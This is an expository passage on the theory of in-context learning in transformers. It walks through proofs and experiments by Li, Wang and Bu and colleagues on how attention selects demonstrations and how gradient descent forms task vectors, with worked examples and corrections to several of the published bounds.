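$$\frac{\eta}{M_1}\,\zeta\,\gamma\,\delta\,\beta^4 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of attention still on demonstrations that don't match the query, $\zeta$ is the strength of the neurons' response to labels, and $\delta$ is the small starting scale of the matrices. The factor $1/M_1$ reflects how often each pattern appears in the query. As $\zeta$ grows, attention shifts faster toward the matching demonstrations, which gives the neurons a cleaner label to learn from.

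Growth slows once most of the attention is in the right place, because $\gamma$ is then small. If $S$ is the accumulated change, the proof gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-S^2}.$$

The fraction in front is the ratio of non-matching to matching demonstrations, which is 1.5 when $\alpha=0.8$.

When $S$ reaches $\sqrt{\log M_1}$, the bound on misplaced attention is $(2-\alpha)/(\alpha M_1)$, or 1.5% for 100 patterns and $\alpha=0.8$. Li and colleagues state the final result more strongly, saying that for any constant $C>1$, matching demonstrations get at least $1-\Theta(M_1^{-C})$ of the attention. They say this takes $\eta^{-1}M_1\sqrt{\log M_1}$ steps, up to constants. This count relies on an approximation of how $\gamma$ shrinks from one step to the next, so it is less certain than the direction of the change.

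### A prompt with three demonstrations

Suppose there are six relevant patterns of length 3, and the task assigns $+1$ to $\mu_1$ and $-1$ to $\mu_2$. The query is $\mu_1+0.4\nu_2$, so the right answer is $+1$. There are three demonstrations, and only one contains $\mu_1$.

| Demonstration | Label | Attention before training | Attention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1-0.3\nu_5$ | $+1$ | 41.7% | 80% |
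| $\mu_2+0.2\nu_3$ | $-1$ | 29.1% | 10% |
| $\mu_4+0.1\nu_1$ | $-1$ (random) | 29.1% | 10% |

The starting shares follow from setting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to 0.2 times the identity on the inputs, the largest starting scale Li and colleagues allow. The matching demonstration then has a score of $0.2^2\times3^2=0.36$, and the others have scores of zero. The 80% figure comes from an illustration in their paper and requires the matching demonstration's score to exceed the others by about 2.1.

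Before training, attention averages the label parts to $(0.417-0.291-0.291)\,q=-0.165\,q$, which has the wrong sign because the two wrong labels together get more weight than the right one. After training, the average is $(0.8-0.1-0.1)\,q=0.6\,q$, which has the correct sign.

The neurons then turn this into an answer. Li and colleagues prove that the input part of each lucky neuron's weights comes to point along $\bar\mu$, the average of all relevant patterns. The label part comes to point along $q$ if the neuron counts towards $+1$ and along $-q$ if it counts towards $-1$, with a cosine similarity of at least $1-\Theta(1)/M_1$.

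For the example, let the weights be exactly $(\bar\mu,q)$ and $(\bar\mu,-q)$, each for half of the neurons, and let $q$ have length 1. The input part contributes $3^2/6=1.5$ to every neuron, however attention divides itself among the demonstrations, because the shares add up to 1. Only the label part makes a difference:

$$\text{neurons for }{+1}:\ 1.5+0.6=2.1,\qquad \text{neurons for }{-1}:\ 1.5-0.6=0.9 .$$

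The output is half the difference, $F=0.6$, and the network predicts $+1$. The hinge loss is still $1-0.6=0.4$, so training keeps strengthening the neurons and sharpening attention until $F$ reaches 1.

### Experiments and pruning

Li and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data of the same form, with 6 relevant and 24 irrelevant patterns, $\beta=3$, $\alpha=0.8$ and 20 demonstrations per training prompt. They trained the one-layer network on 6 tasks, leaving 24 unseen. As predicted, attention concentrated on matching demonstrations, and most neurons aligned with $\bar\mu$ and $\pm q$. When they varied $\alpha$, the number of training steps scaled as $\alpha^{-2/3}$ and the prompt length as $1/\alpha$. A small GPT-2 with three layers and two heads also needed longer test prompts when fewer demonstrations were useful. Since the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, these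 results check the theorem's approximations but can't show that language has the same structure.

They also compared the one-layer network with standard classifiers, such as logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods, fitted to the demonstrations in each prompt. The network had little advantage when 80% of the demonstrations contained a deciding pattern, but at 60% it needed the fewest demonstrations to reach a small error. A standard classifier has to fit the random labels along with the others, while the trained network has learned to ignore them.

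Another theorem covers pruning, which reduces the computation a network needs by deleting some of its neurons. After training, a constant fraction of the neurons have large weights, and the rest have weights of length at most about $1/\sqrt{M_2}$. Deleting all the small ones leaves an error of $O(\varepsilon+M_1^{-1/2})$, but deleting a fraction $R$ of the large ones produces an error of at least order $R$. In the experiment, about 15% of the neurons were small, and deleting them did no harm. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for such a small problem, because with six patterns $M_1^{-1/2}$ is already 0.41.

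### Why this network needs no task vector

After training, the attention output is close to $(\mu_j,q)$ or $(\mu_j,-q)$, where $\mu_j$ is the query's pattern and $\pm q$ represents the label of the matching demonstrations. The network retrieves this label as its answer without forming a vector for the task as a whole.

If the query in the example contained $\mu_2$ instead, the same three demonstrations would send attention to the second demonstration, and the label part would be close to $-q$. The vector would reverse even though the task is the same. If someone saved the vector from the first query and inserted it into a run on the second, as Hendel and colleagues did with language models, the network would wrongly answer $+1$. A task vector for "capital of", by contrast, should work for Poland as well as for China.

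Looking up a label also requires a demonstration with the query's pattern, which is why the theorem sets a minimum length for test prompts. Li and colleagues note that their analysis extends to tasks where several patterns share a label, but the prompt must still contain the query's own pattern. The prompt "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" has no demonstration about China, so the model can't copy "Beijing" from it. The model has to infer the relation from the other country-capital pairs and recall the city from its training.

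The account of attention carries over to the study of task vectors. In this account, the training signal comes from how much each demonstration helps with the answer. But the rule for choosing demonstrations may differ when none of them matches the query.

### What attracts attention in pretrained models

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six pretrained Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. To see how individual demonstrations contribute, they computed a function vector for each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts.

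For each demonstration, they blocked attention so that the final token could see only that demonstration and the query. This gave a partial vector $v_i$. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum,

$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i,$$

with one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. That figure is less striking than it looks, because partial vectors taken from the wrong prompts often still gave 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the agreement must come from what all demonstrations of a task have in common.

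The sum also works when injected into a prompt without demonstrations. In a June 2026 talk, Wang and colleagues reported that it recovers at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy. The main tests used 3 or 5 demonstrations. In a preliminary check with 20, on two tasks and two Gemma models, recovery ranged from 82% to 112%.

To find out what determines the attention weights, Wang and colleagues built prompts containing ambiguous demonstrations. In a past-tense task, "let → let" could also mean "copy the word", while "make → made" rules out copying. They used two ambiguous demonstrations for every unambiguous one and varied their positions. On ordinary tasks such as capitals, attention depended mostly on position, with later demonstrations getting more. In the mixed prompts, the unambiguous demonstrations generally got more attention.

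They confirmed the cause by swapping keys, the vectors that attention compares with the final token's query vector. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with those of unambiguous ones, the preference disappeared and attention again depended largely on position.

The preference is much stronger when demonstrations can exchange information in earlier layers. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention in the intact model but only 32% when the researchers blocked this exchange. An even split would give them 30%. The fitted weights shift in the same direction. The table shows them for Gemma-2 2B on past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, where the second and fourth are unambiguous.

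| Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with exchange blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Weight in the intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The last demonstration goes from having the largest weight to having none. A network with a single attention layer can't produce this change, because it has no earlier layer in which the demonstrations can exchange information.

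Sharing information between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing where attention goes or what content it collects. Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately by combining queries and keys from one run with values from another. Across 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt layout, changing the queries and keys added at least five percentage points of accuracy in 146, while changing the values did so in 56. On ordinary tasks, neither change added five points in 48 of 90 combinations. Redirecting attention therefore matters most when some demonstrations reveal more about the task than others.

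This supports the idea that attention reweights demonstrations, but not that it generally does so by matching them to the query. Wang and colleagues replaced the final token's query vector with one from a prompt whose demonstrations belonged to an unrelated task, or from a prompt with a different query word. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the demonstrations did more damage and moved attention away from the unambiguous demonstrations. Changing the query word mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. The query word mattered more for capitalization and, among the ordinary tasks, for naming capitals.

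In the tasks of Li and colleagues, the two rules select the same demonstrations, because those that match the query are also the ones that reliably show its label. Training that rewards attention to useful demonstrations therefore produces matching. In the pretrained models, a demonstration can reveal the task without resembling the query. However, Wang and colleagues looked only at heads already known to carry task information, so other heads in the same models may still match demonstrations to the query.

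## How gradient descent produces a task vector

To complete "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", a network can't copy a label from the prompt, as the network of Li and colleagues does. It has to add a vector for "capital of" to the query. Bu and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent can produce such a vector. They train the network only on single sentences such as "What is the capital of Japan? Tokyo" and test it on prompts with demonstrations.

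### The network and its training

The value matrix $W_V$ is linear, so it makes no difference whether the network transforms the words before or after averaging them. Let $\bar s=\sum_j\pi_jT_j$ be the attention-weighted average of all words before the query $x$. The network's output is then

$$h=\frac{W_V\bar s}{\|W_V\bar s\|}+x .$$

The query sets the attention shares $\pi_j$, but it never passes through $W_V$.

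In a training sentence, none of the $M$ words before the query contains an item feature, so the $\pm b_k$ in the answer can only come from the query. Most of the $a_k$ must come from the task word, such as "capital", because the query contains only a tenth of the amount needed.

Training starts from random Gaussian weights, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$ for the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and $\sigma_1$ for those of $W_V$. The initial $W_V$ maps any unit vector to a random vector of length about $\sigma_1\sqrt d$. Gradient descent then updates all three matrices on a fixed sample of $N$ sentences, with step size $\eta$ for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and a smaller step size $\eta q_V$ for $W_V$. Training stops when the 0-1 loss on the test distribution reaches a target $\varepsilon$. Bu and colleagues describe the training loss as "$L_2$-regularized", which would mean a penalty on large weights,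 but neither their formula for the loss nor their gradients include one.

### Conditions on the data, the starting weights and the step sizes

The results hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ under a list of conditions that share one "sufficiently large" constant $C$.

| Quantity | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension $d$ | At least $CM^2\log(K'^2N^2M^2/\delta)$ | Random vectors are nearly perpendicular |
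| Training sentences $N$ | At least $CK\log(1/\delta)$ and $CKK'\log(1/\delta)/M$ | All tasks and common words appear about equally often |
| Tasks $K$ | At least $C\log(1/\delta)$ | Needed for the result on demonstration training |
| Common words $K'$ | At least $CM$ and $CK$ | No common word becomes strongly tied to one task |
| Starting scales $\sigma_0,\sigma_1$ | At most $1/(C\sqrt d)$, with one further upper limit each | The random start has little influence |
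| Noise $\sigma_p$ | At most $1/(C\sqrt d)$ | The noise in a word is short compared with $a_k$ |
| Step sizes | $\eta$ below an upper limit, $q_V$ between two limits | Attention and $W_V$ change at compatible speeds |

The lower limit on $q_V$ prevents attention from getting too far ahead of $W_V$. It keeps the task word's share of attention below 95% during the first phase of training. The printed upper limit is

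$$q_V\le\frac{\sigma_1^2d}{C\log\sqrt{\log(K'^2/\delta)/d}} .$$

The condition on $d$ makes the number under the root less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and no positive $q_V$ satisfies this limit. The error looks harmless, because the inequality that the limit is meant to guarantee holds for every positive $q_V$.

The paper's own simulations are far from meeting these conditions. With 30 positions, 100 common words and 200 sentences, the condition on $d$ requires about 26,000 dimensions even if $C=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, but the simulations use 3,000. Their $q_V$ of $10^{-5}$ is about a thousandth of the lower limit.

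### What Bu and colleagues prove

After training on question-answer sentences, the network receives a prompt with demonstrations of some task $k$, either as bare pairs or as full questions. Let $h_0=W_V\bar s$ be the output of attention before normalization and before the network adds the query. Bu and colleagues prove that at some time of order at least $\sigma_1^2dK/(\eta q_V)$,

$$\cos\langle h_0,a_k\rangle=\Theta(1),\qquad \cos\langle h_0,u\rangle=o(1),$$

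where $u$ is any other task concept, any item feature or any common word. The output therefore has a substantial component along the right task vector and almost none along any other meaningful direction.

The vector doesn't have to be close to $a_k$ as a whole. It can have a cosine of 0.5 with $a_k$ and spread the rest of its length over 3,000 other directions, with a cosine of about 0.016 with each. The remainder barely affects the ranking of answers because each dictionary entry overlaps very little with it.

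The normalized output has length 1, so its component along $a_k$ equals this cosine. Without noise, "Beijing" overtakes "China" once the component exceeds about 0.37. A cosine of $\Theta(1)$ could be smaller than that, so the result about wrong answers needs a more precise bound from later in training. For any $\varepsilon>0$, Bu and colleagues prove that the 0-1 loss falls to $\varepsilon$ or less within

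$$t=O\!\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2d^2KM}{\eta q_V}\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

steps. Cutting the error from 10% to 0.1% only triples this bound. But the bound is larger than the time in the first result by a factor of $dM\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 400,000 for 3,000 dimensions, 30 positions and a 1% error. It is an upper limit, and real training can be much faster.

The noise in the test prompts' words can have a standard deviation of at most order $1/\sqrt{K\log(L/\varepsilon)}$, where $K$ is the number of tasks, $L$ is the prompt's length and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Each prompt also needs at least order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(2\log K)$ demonstrations, so that other tasks don't interfere. Any other given task appears in all $2J$ words of $J$ demonstrations with probability $K^{-2J}$, and the formula gives the $J$ at which this probability falls to $\varepsilon$. With 100 tasks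 and a 1% error, that $J$ is 0.5, so one demonstration is enough, ignoring the constant factor.

Bu and colleagues add two results that match experiments on language models. The network can form the task vector from the demonstrations without a query word, much as Hendel and colleagues extracted theirs with a dummy query. Adding the vector from one prompt to another query of the same task also gives the right answer, as in the experiments of Merullo and colleagues.

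### The gradient of the value matrix

Let $g$ be the vector of the right answer minus the average of all dictionary vectors, weighted by the probabilities $\omega_i$ that the model gives them:

$$g=u_{\text{answer}}-\sum_i\omega_iu_i .$$

Moving the output along $g$ makes the right answer more probable. The direction in which gradient descent changes $W_V$ is

$$-\nabla_{W_V}L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{(Pg)\,\bar s^{\top}}{\|W_V\bar s\|}\right],\qquad Pg=g-(g^\top\hat h)\,\hat h,\qquad \hat h=\frac{W_V\bar s}{\|W_V\bar s\|},$$

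where the average runs over the training sentences.

The product $(Pg)\,\bar s^\top$ strengthens the link from the attended words to the direction needed for the answer. The projection $P$ removes the part of $g$ that lies along the current output, because normalization would cancel any change in that direction. The denominator also comes from normalization, since a given change in $W_V$ turns a longer output less.

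Normalization keeps the scores within a narrow range, so $g$ hardly changes during training, whereas in an ordinary classifier it shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the right answer. Bu and colleagues show that the probability of every dictionary entry stays within a factor of about 13 of $1/(7K+K')$ throughout training, so $g$ stays close to the vector of the right answer.

In sentences about one task, attention gives the task word $a_k$ a share $\pi$, and the answer is $(a_k\pm b_k)/\sqrt2$. Every such sentence strengthens the link from $a_k$ to itself. The link from $a_k$ to $b_k$ is pushed about equally often in each direction, so the pushes nearly cancel. A common word such as "the" occurs with every task, so its link to any one $a_k$ grows only about $M/K'$ times as fast as the link from $a_k$ to itself. The condition $K'\ge CM$ keeps that ratio small, although the weak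 links from the many common words in a long question can add up.

The proof therefore follows one number per task,

$$w_k=a_k^\top W_Va_k,$$

which measures how much of $a_k$ is left after $W_V$ has transformed it. It starts at a small random value of about $\pm\sigma_1$, and on average it changes in each step by

$$\Delta w_k\approx\frac{\eta q_V}{K}\cdot\frac{\pi\;a_k^\top Pg}{\|W_V\bar s\|} .$$

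The factor $1/K$ is the share of training sentences about task $k$.

### Phase 1: steady growth and accelerating attention

At first $w_k$ is too small to affect the length of the output, so the denominator stays about constant and $w_k$ grows linearly. Bu and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and the random start,

$$\frac{\eta q_V\,t}{\sigma_1\sqrt d\,MK}\;\le\; w_k\;\le\;\frac{\eta q_V\,t}{\sigma_1\sqrt d\,K} .$$

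The bounds differ by a factor of $M$ because the task word's share of attention can be anywhere between about $1/M$ and nearly 1.

These rates depend on the starting length of the output, which the paper gives as $\sigma_1d$ in the main text and $\sigma_1\sqrt d$ in the appendix. The rest of the proof uses $\sigma_1\sqrt d$, but even that is too large when attention is spread evenly, because the average of $M$ nearly perpendicular vectors of length $\sigma_1\sqrt d$ has a length of only $\sigma_1\sqrt{d/M}$. With 30 positions, some rates could therefore be off by a factor of about five, though $w_k$ would still grow.

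Attention changes at the same time. By the chain rule, a small rise in the score of word $j$ changes the log-probability of the right answer at the rate

$$\pi_j\,\frac{(Pg)^\top W_VT_j}{\|W_V\bar s\|} .$$

The appendix gives a coefficient that omits some cross terms between words, but it has the same order of magnitude for the task word. The rate is close to zero for common words. For the task word it is roughly proportional to $w_k$, so attention starts to move there only once $w_k$ is positive. If $w_k$ starts below zero, attention first moves slightly the wrong way, until gradient descent corrects the sign of $w_k$.

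Since the query contains $0.1\,a_k$, the task word's score is approximately $0.1\,A_k$, with

$$A_k=(W_Qa_k)^\top(W_Ka_k).$$

The item feature in the query is $+b_k$ in half of the sentences and $-b_k$ in the other half, so attention has no consistent item feature to match.

In each step, $A_k$ grows by an amount proportional to $\|W_Qa_k\|^2+\|W_Ka_k\|^2$. This sum is always positive, which is why the proof works when training starts from random weights. At the start, $A_k$ is a random number of order $\sigma_0^2\sqrt d$ and may have the wrong sign. The sum is of order $\sigma_0^2d$, about 55 times larger when $d=3{,}000$, so the growth soon outweighs the initial value.

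Because $w_k$ grows linearly, the growth rate of $A_k$ rises in proportion to time. The appendix compares it with the sequence

$$f_{t+1}=f_t+\alpha\,(t-t_0)f_t,$$

for a constant $\alpha$ and a starting time $t_0$, and concludes that it grows at least quadratically and at most like $e^{\alpha t^2/2}$. More attention to the task word also raises $\pi$, and with it the growth of $w_k$.

### Phase 2: slower growth

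After about $\sigma_1^2dK/(\eta q_V)$ steps, the part of the output along $a_k$ is large enough to affect its total length. The denominator $\|W_V\bar s\|$ now grows with $w_k$, so Bu and colleagues compare $w_k$ with a sequence whose steps shrink as it grows:

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\frac{D}{c_t},\qquad D>0 .$$

The constant $D$ is of order $\eta q_V/K$, or $\eta q_V/(MK)$ for the lower bound. To solve the equation, replace the steps with continuous time. If $x(t)$ starts at the same value as $c_t$ at time $t_1$, then

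$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac Dx\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d(x^2)}{dt}=2D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x(t)=\sqrt{2D(t-t_1)+c_{t_1}^2}.$$

The discrete sequence can't fall below this curve. Squaring the original equation gives

$$c_{t+1}^2=c_t^2+2D+\frac{D^2}{c_t^2}\;\ge\;c_t^2+2D,$$

so $c_t^2$ rises by at least $2D$ per step. For an upper bound, write $c_t$ as its starting value plus all the steps so far. Since $c_\tau\ge x(\tau)$, each step $D/c_\tau$ is at most $D/x(\tau)$. Keep the first step separate and bound the others by an integral:

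$$c_t\;\le\;c_{t_1}+\frac D{c_{t_1}}+\int_{t_1}^{t}\frac{D}{x(\tau)}\,d\tau\;=\;x(t)+\frac{D}{c_{t_1}} .$$

The last equality holds because $D/x$ is the derivative of $x$, so the integral is $x(t)-c_{t_1}$. Together the bounds give

$$x(t)\le c_t\le x(t)+\frac{D}{c_{t_1}} .$$

The solution in the appendix has $D$ instead of $2D$ under the root. The lower bound still holds, but the upper bound fails, for example when $c_{t_1}=1$ and $D=0.5$.

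| Steps after $t_1$ | $c_t$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.414 | 1.914 | 1.725 |
| 2 | 1.833 | 1.732 | 2.232 | 1.914 |
| 3 | 2.106 | 2.000 | 2.500 | 2.081 |
| 4 | 2.343 | 2.236 | 2.736 | 2.232 |

The missing factor doesn't change the rate, and the constants in the later lemmas can absorb it. The sequence reaches about 10.1 after 100 steps and 20.1 after 400, so quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles its value. The paper likewise concludes that $w_k$ grows like $\sqrt t$ in this phase.

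Attention also grows more slowly. Its gradient contains the factor $1-\pi$, which shrinks as the task word gains attention, and is divided by the output length, which grows. The appendix shows that $A_k$ now grows no faster than a power of $t$.

The lower bound on attention is less well supported. It depends on a quantity that contains the factor $\sigma_1^2d$, which is at most $1/C^2$ under the conditions, but the derivation drops this factor between two steps. With the factor restored, the bound is too weak to show that attention concentrates on the task word. The lemma's explicit bound on the final attention share is also only an upper bound.

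However, the proof doesn't need concentrated attention. To show that $w_k$ grows, Bu and colleagues assume only that the task word keeps about $1/M$ of the attention, roughly its share at the start. In this argument, the task vector comes mainly from training $W_V$, and attention speeds up the process.

### A limit on the growth of the value matrix

The square-root law has a more serious problem. Doubling $W_V$ doubles both $W_V\bar s$ and its length, so the normalized output and the loss stay the same. The gradient therefore has no component along $W_V$ itself:

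$$\langle W_V,\nabla_{W_V}L\rangle=0 .$$

The gradient formula above confirms this, since $Pg$ is perpendicular to $W_V\bar s$. By Pythagoras, each update adds only the square of a small step to the squared size of the matrix:

$$\|W_V^{(t+1)}\|_F^2=\|W_V^{(t)}\|_F^2+(\eta q_V)^2\,\|\nabla_{W_V}L\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. When the steps are small, the total size of $W_V$ stays almost constant. The conditions set no lower limit on $\eta$, so the theorem has to cover this case, and $w_k$ can't keep growing like $\sqrt t$ in a matrix whose size is fixed.

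The lemma wrongly treats $a_k^\top Pg$ as bounded below by a positive constant. Once the output points mostly along $a_k$, the projection removes most of the useful gradient. If $c$ is the cosine between the output and $a_k$, then $a_k^\top Pg\approx(1-c^2)/\sqrt2$, which tends to zero as $c$ approaches 1.

The task vector can still form, because $W_Va_k$ can turn towards $a_k$ without getting longer. This is easy to see when all attention is on the task word. Then $\bar s=a_k$, and $W_Va_k$ keeps its starting length of about $\sigma_1\sqrt d$, so $w_k=c\,\sigma_1\sqrt d$. Putting this into the formula for $\Delta w_k$ gives

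$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{1-c^2}{\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{\sqrt2\,K\sigma_1^2d}{\eta q_V},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c(t)=\tanh(t/\tau)$$

if the cosine starts at zero. It rises linearly at first, passes 0.37 at about $0.4\,\tau$ and 0.9 at about $1.5\,\tau$, and then approaches 1. The time scale $\tau$ has the same order as the length of phase 1 in the paper. In this simplified case, the main conclusion survives and training is much faster than the bound of Bu and colleagues, but $w_k$ levels off at $\sigma_1\sqrt d$.

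The claim about noise in the test prompts is harder to defend. Noise has components in all $d$ directions, so after passing through $W_V$ it has a length of about $\sigma_p\|W_V\|_F$. Bu and colleagues conclude that $\|W_V\|_F$ ends up on the order of $\sqrt K\,w_k$, which fits the noise level of about $1/\sqrt K$ that they allow. But if $\|W_V\|_F$ stays at its starting value of $\sigma_1d$ while $w_k$ stops at $\sigma_1\sqrt d$, the noise is shorter than the task vector only when $\sigma_p$ is below about $1/\sqrt d$. For two tasks, prompts of length 30, a 1% error and $d=3{,}000$, this limit is about 0.02 instead of 0.25. Averaging over many words relaxes it somewhat.

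### From single sentences to prompts with demonstrations

The network was trained on the word "capital" followed by a country, but never on a list of example pairs. It can handle such a list because the vectors for the answers "Tokyo" and "Paris" include the full vector for "capital".

For the query "China", a word containing an amount $r$ of $a_k$ scores about $0.1\,r\,A_k$. The table shows the result for $A_k=30$, leaving out noise and extra meanings.

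| Word | Amount of $a_k$ | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| Tokyo | 1 | 3.0 | 46.9% |
| France | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1% |
| Paris | 1 | 3.0 | 46.9% |

The answers together get 94% of the attention, and the averaged word $\bar s$ contains $0.94\,a_k$. If attention were spread evenly, $\bar s$ would still contain $0.55\,a_k$. Every word in the demonstrations contributes something along $a_k$ whichever query attention uses, which is why the vector can form without a real query.

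The average may also contain item features. If Japan and France have opposite signs, their features cancel. If they have the same sign, $\bar s$ contains a full $b_k$ or $-b_k$, which would push the network towards one particular answer if $W_V$ passed it on unchanged. But item features never appear before the query in the training sentences, so $W_V$ is not trained on them. It turns $b_k$ into a random vector of length about $\sigma_1\sqrt d$, nearly perpendicular to every dictionary entry.

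This random vector makes the output longer and so weakens the task vector after normalization. Suppose that $w_k$ has levelled off at $\sigma_1\sqrt d$ and that all item features have the same sign. With even attention, the cosine with $a_k$ is

$$\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.55^2+1^2}}\approx0.48 ,$$

and with the attention in the table it is about 0.69. Both are above 0.37, so the right answer ranks first even in this unfavourable case. Attention isn't essential here, but it widens the margin.

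Finally, the residual connection adds the query to the attention output. The appendix bounds the 0-1 loss by the probability that the query word scores higher than the answer. Bu and colleagues find that the cosine must grow with $\sigma_p\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ to exceed the noise. Because the attention output contains almost nothing specific to Japan or France, the same vector works for any other query in the task.

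Dong and colleagues instead conjecture that a task vector encodes a single demonstration distilled from those in the prompt, and they support this with linear transformers trained on demonstrations. In the terms of Bu and colleagues, a single demonstration would include an item feature as well as $a_k$. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they concern different networks and training data. The clean vector in the proof depends on training sentences that have no item features in the words before the query.

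## Why question-answer training succeeds where demonstration training fails

Training the network on the kind of prompt it will face in the test, with several demonstrations followed by a query, might seem better than training it on single sentences. Bu and colleagues prove that it works worse. After such training, the attention output $h_0$ for a prompt about task $k$ satisfies

$$\cos\langle h_0,a_k\rangle=\Theta(1),\qquad \cos\langle h_0,b_k\rangle=\Theta(1).$$

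After demonstration training, the model's output still contains the task concept, but it also contains an item feature from the demonstrations instead of the query. By the time question-answer training has reduced the 0-1 loss to a chosen $\varepsilon$, the loss under demonstration training is still $\Theta(1)$, which doesn't shrink with $\varepsilon$. The result holds for both bare pairs such as "Japan Tokyo" and demonstrations written as full questions, so explicit task words such as "capital" don't prevent the failure.

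### How item features enter the value matrix

Take a prompt of bare pairs and leave out noise and extra meanings. The attention-weighted average of the words before the query is then

$$\bar s=r\,a_k+\bar y\,b_k .$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average sign of the item features in the demonstrations. It is 1 if they all contain $+b_k$ and 0 if half contain $+b_k$ and half contain $-b_k$. When attention is spread evenly, $r$ is 0.55. In a question-answer sentence, the $b_k$ term is missing.

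The gradient of $W_V$ links $\bar s$ to the direction needed for the answer, which is about $(a_k+y\,b_k)/\sqrt2$, where $y$ is the sign of the query's item feature. Early in training, the link from $b_k$ to itself therefore changes in proportion to an average over the training prompts:

$$\Delta\big(b_k^\top W_Vb_k\big)\;\propto\;\mathbb E[\,y\,\bar y\,].$$

A prompt pushes the item link up if most of its demonstrations share the query's sign, and down if most have the opposite sign. The signs are independent, so if attention ignores item features, these pushes average to zero over all possible prompts. In a finite sample, the average is almost never exactly zero. With 100 prompts per task and 14 demonstrations per prompt, roughly the size of the paper's simulations, its magnitude is typically about $1/\sqrt{1400}\approx0.027$. The corresponding number for the link from $a_k$ to itself is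 0.55, so the item link at first grows only about a twentieth as fast.

Later in training, once the attention output points mostly along $a_k$, the projection in the gradient removes the part along $a_k$ and leaves $y\,b_k/\sqrt2$. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the attention output points towards the whole answer, a roughly even mixture of $a_k$ and $y\,b_k$, even though the residual connection already supplies $y\,b_k$. Gradient descent on a fixed sample therefore keeps adjusting $W_V$ to fit any chance pattern that predicts the query's sign.

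The lemmas of Bu and colleagues follow this growth through the two phases of training. By the end of the first phase, for each sign, at least one task has an item link of order at least $\sigma_1\sqrt d/M$. In the second phase, that task's item link is as large as the task link, up to a constant:

$$|b_k^\top W_Vb_k|=\Theta(a_k^\top W_Va_k).$$

The claim after this lemma that the item components "remain negligible" after demonstration training appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the equation, the theorem and the simulations.

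Here the network memorizes real features of words that happened to occur together, which Bu and colleagues contrast with harmful overfitting in image classifiers, where a network memorizes noise.

Question-answer data has chance patterns too. If 55 of 100 sentences about a task have an answer with $+b_k$ and 45 have one with $-b_k$, the average answer points along $a_k+0.1\,b_k$. Training tilts the task vector by about that much, which is too little to change the top-ranked answer.

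### What a contaminated vector does to the answer

Bu and colleagues give no numerical example of the harm, but their dictionary makes it easy to construct one. Suppose that the normalized attention output is $0.743a-0.669b$ instead of $a$, and that the query is "China", with the vector $0.1a+b$. The residual connection adds them:

$$h=(0.743a-0.669b)+(0.1a+b)=0.843a+0.331b .$$

Two thirds of the query's item feature has cancelled. The table compares the scores with those for the opposite contamination, $+0.669b$.

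| Entry, before scaling to length 1 | Example | Score with $-0.669b$ | Score with $+0.669b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | Beijing | 0.830 | 1.776 |
| $a$ | capital | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| $0.1a+b$ | China | 0.413 | 1.745 |
| $a-b$ | Tokyo | 0.362 | −0.584 |
| $b$ | item feature alone | 0.331 | 1.669 |

In the first case, the network answers "capital" because too little of the item feature remains to single out Beijing. In the second, it answers correctly, but "Beijing" leads "China" by only 0.03, compared with 0.38 for a clean task vector. For the query "Japan", the results swap, so a vector with this much contamination answers correctly for only one of the two items.

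When the vector contains only $a$ and $b$, the error begins once the opposing item component passes about 0.64. If the item component instead has the query's own sign, the network wrongly repeats "China" once that component passes about 0.71.

The contamination varies from prompt to prompt, because it depends on the demonstrations. Suppose that $W_V$ passes on $a$ and $b$ equally strongly and that attention is even across four demonstrations. For the query "China", the possible cases are:

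| Demonstrations containing $+b$ | Probability | Attention output | Top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1/16 | $0.48a-0.88b$ | capital |
| 1 of 4 | 4/16 | $0.74a-0.67b$ | capital |
| 2 of 4 | 6/16 | $a$ | Beijing |
| 3 of 4 | 4/16 | $0.74a+0.67b$ | Beijing |
| 4 of 4 | 1/16 | $0.48a+0.88b$ | China |

The network is wrong in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. With 14 demonstrations, the signs cancel better, and the same assumptions give an error of about 6%. For the error to be larger on long prompts, the item link must be stronger or attention must fall on only a few demonstrations.

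### The simulations and the role of sample size

Bu and colleagues compared the three kinds of training data in simulations with 2 tasks, 200 training examples and prompts of length 30.

| Training data | Epochs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer sentences | 2,000 | Falls to about zero |
| Demonstrations as bare pairs | 5,000 | Stays at about 0.2 |
| Demonstrations as full questions | 5,000 | Stays at about 0.2 |

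The paper's plots of $W_V$ show the item links growing in both kinds of demonstration training and staying small in question-answer training. Demonstration training still teaches the network a good deal, since an error of 0.2 means it picks the right entry out of 114 about four times in five. But further training doesn't remove the remaining errors.

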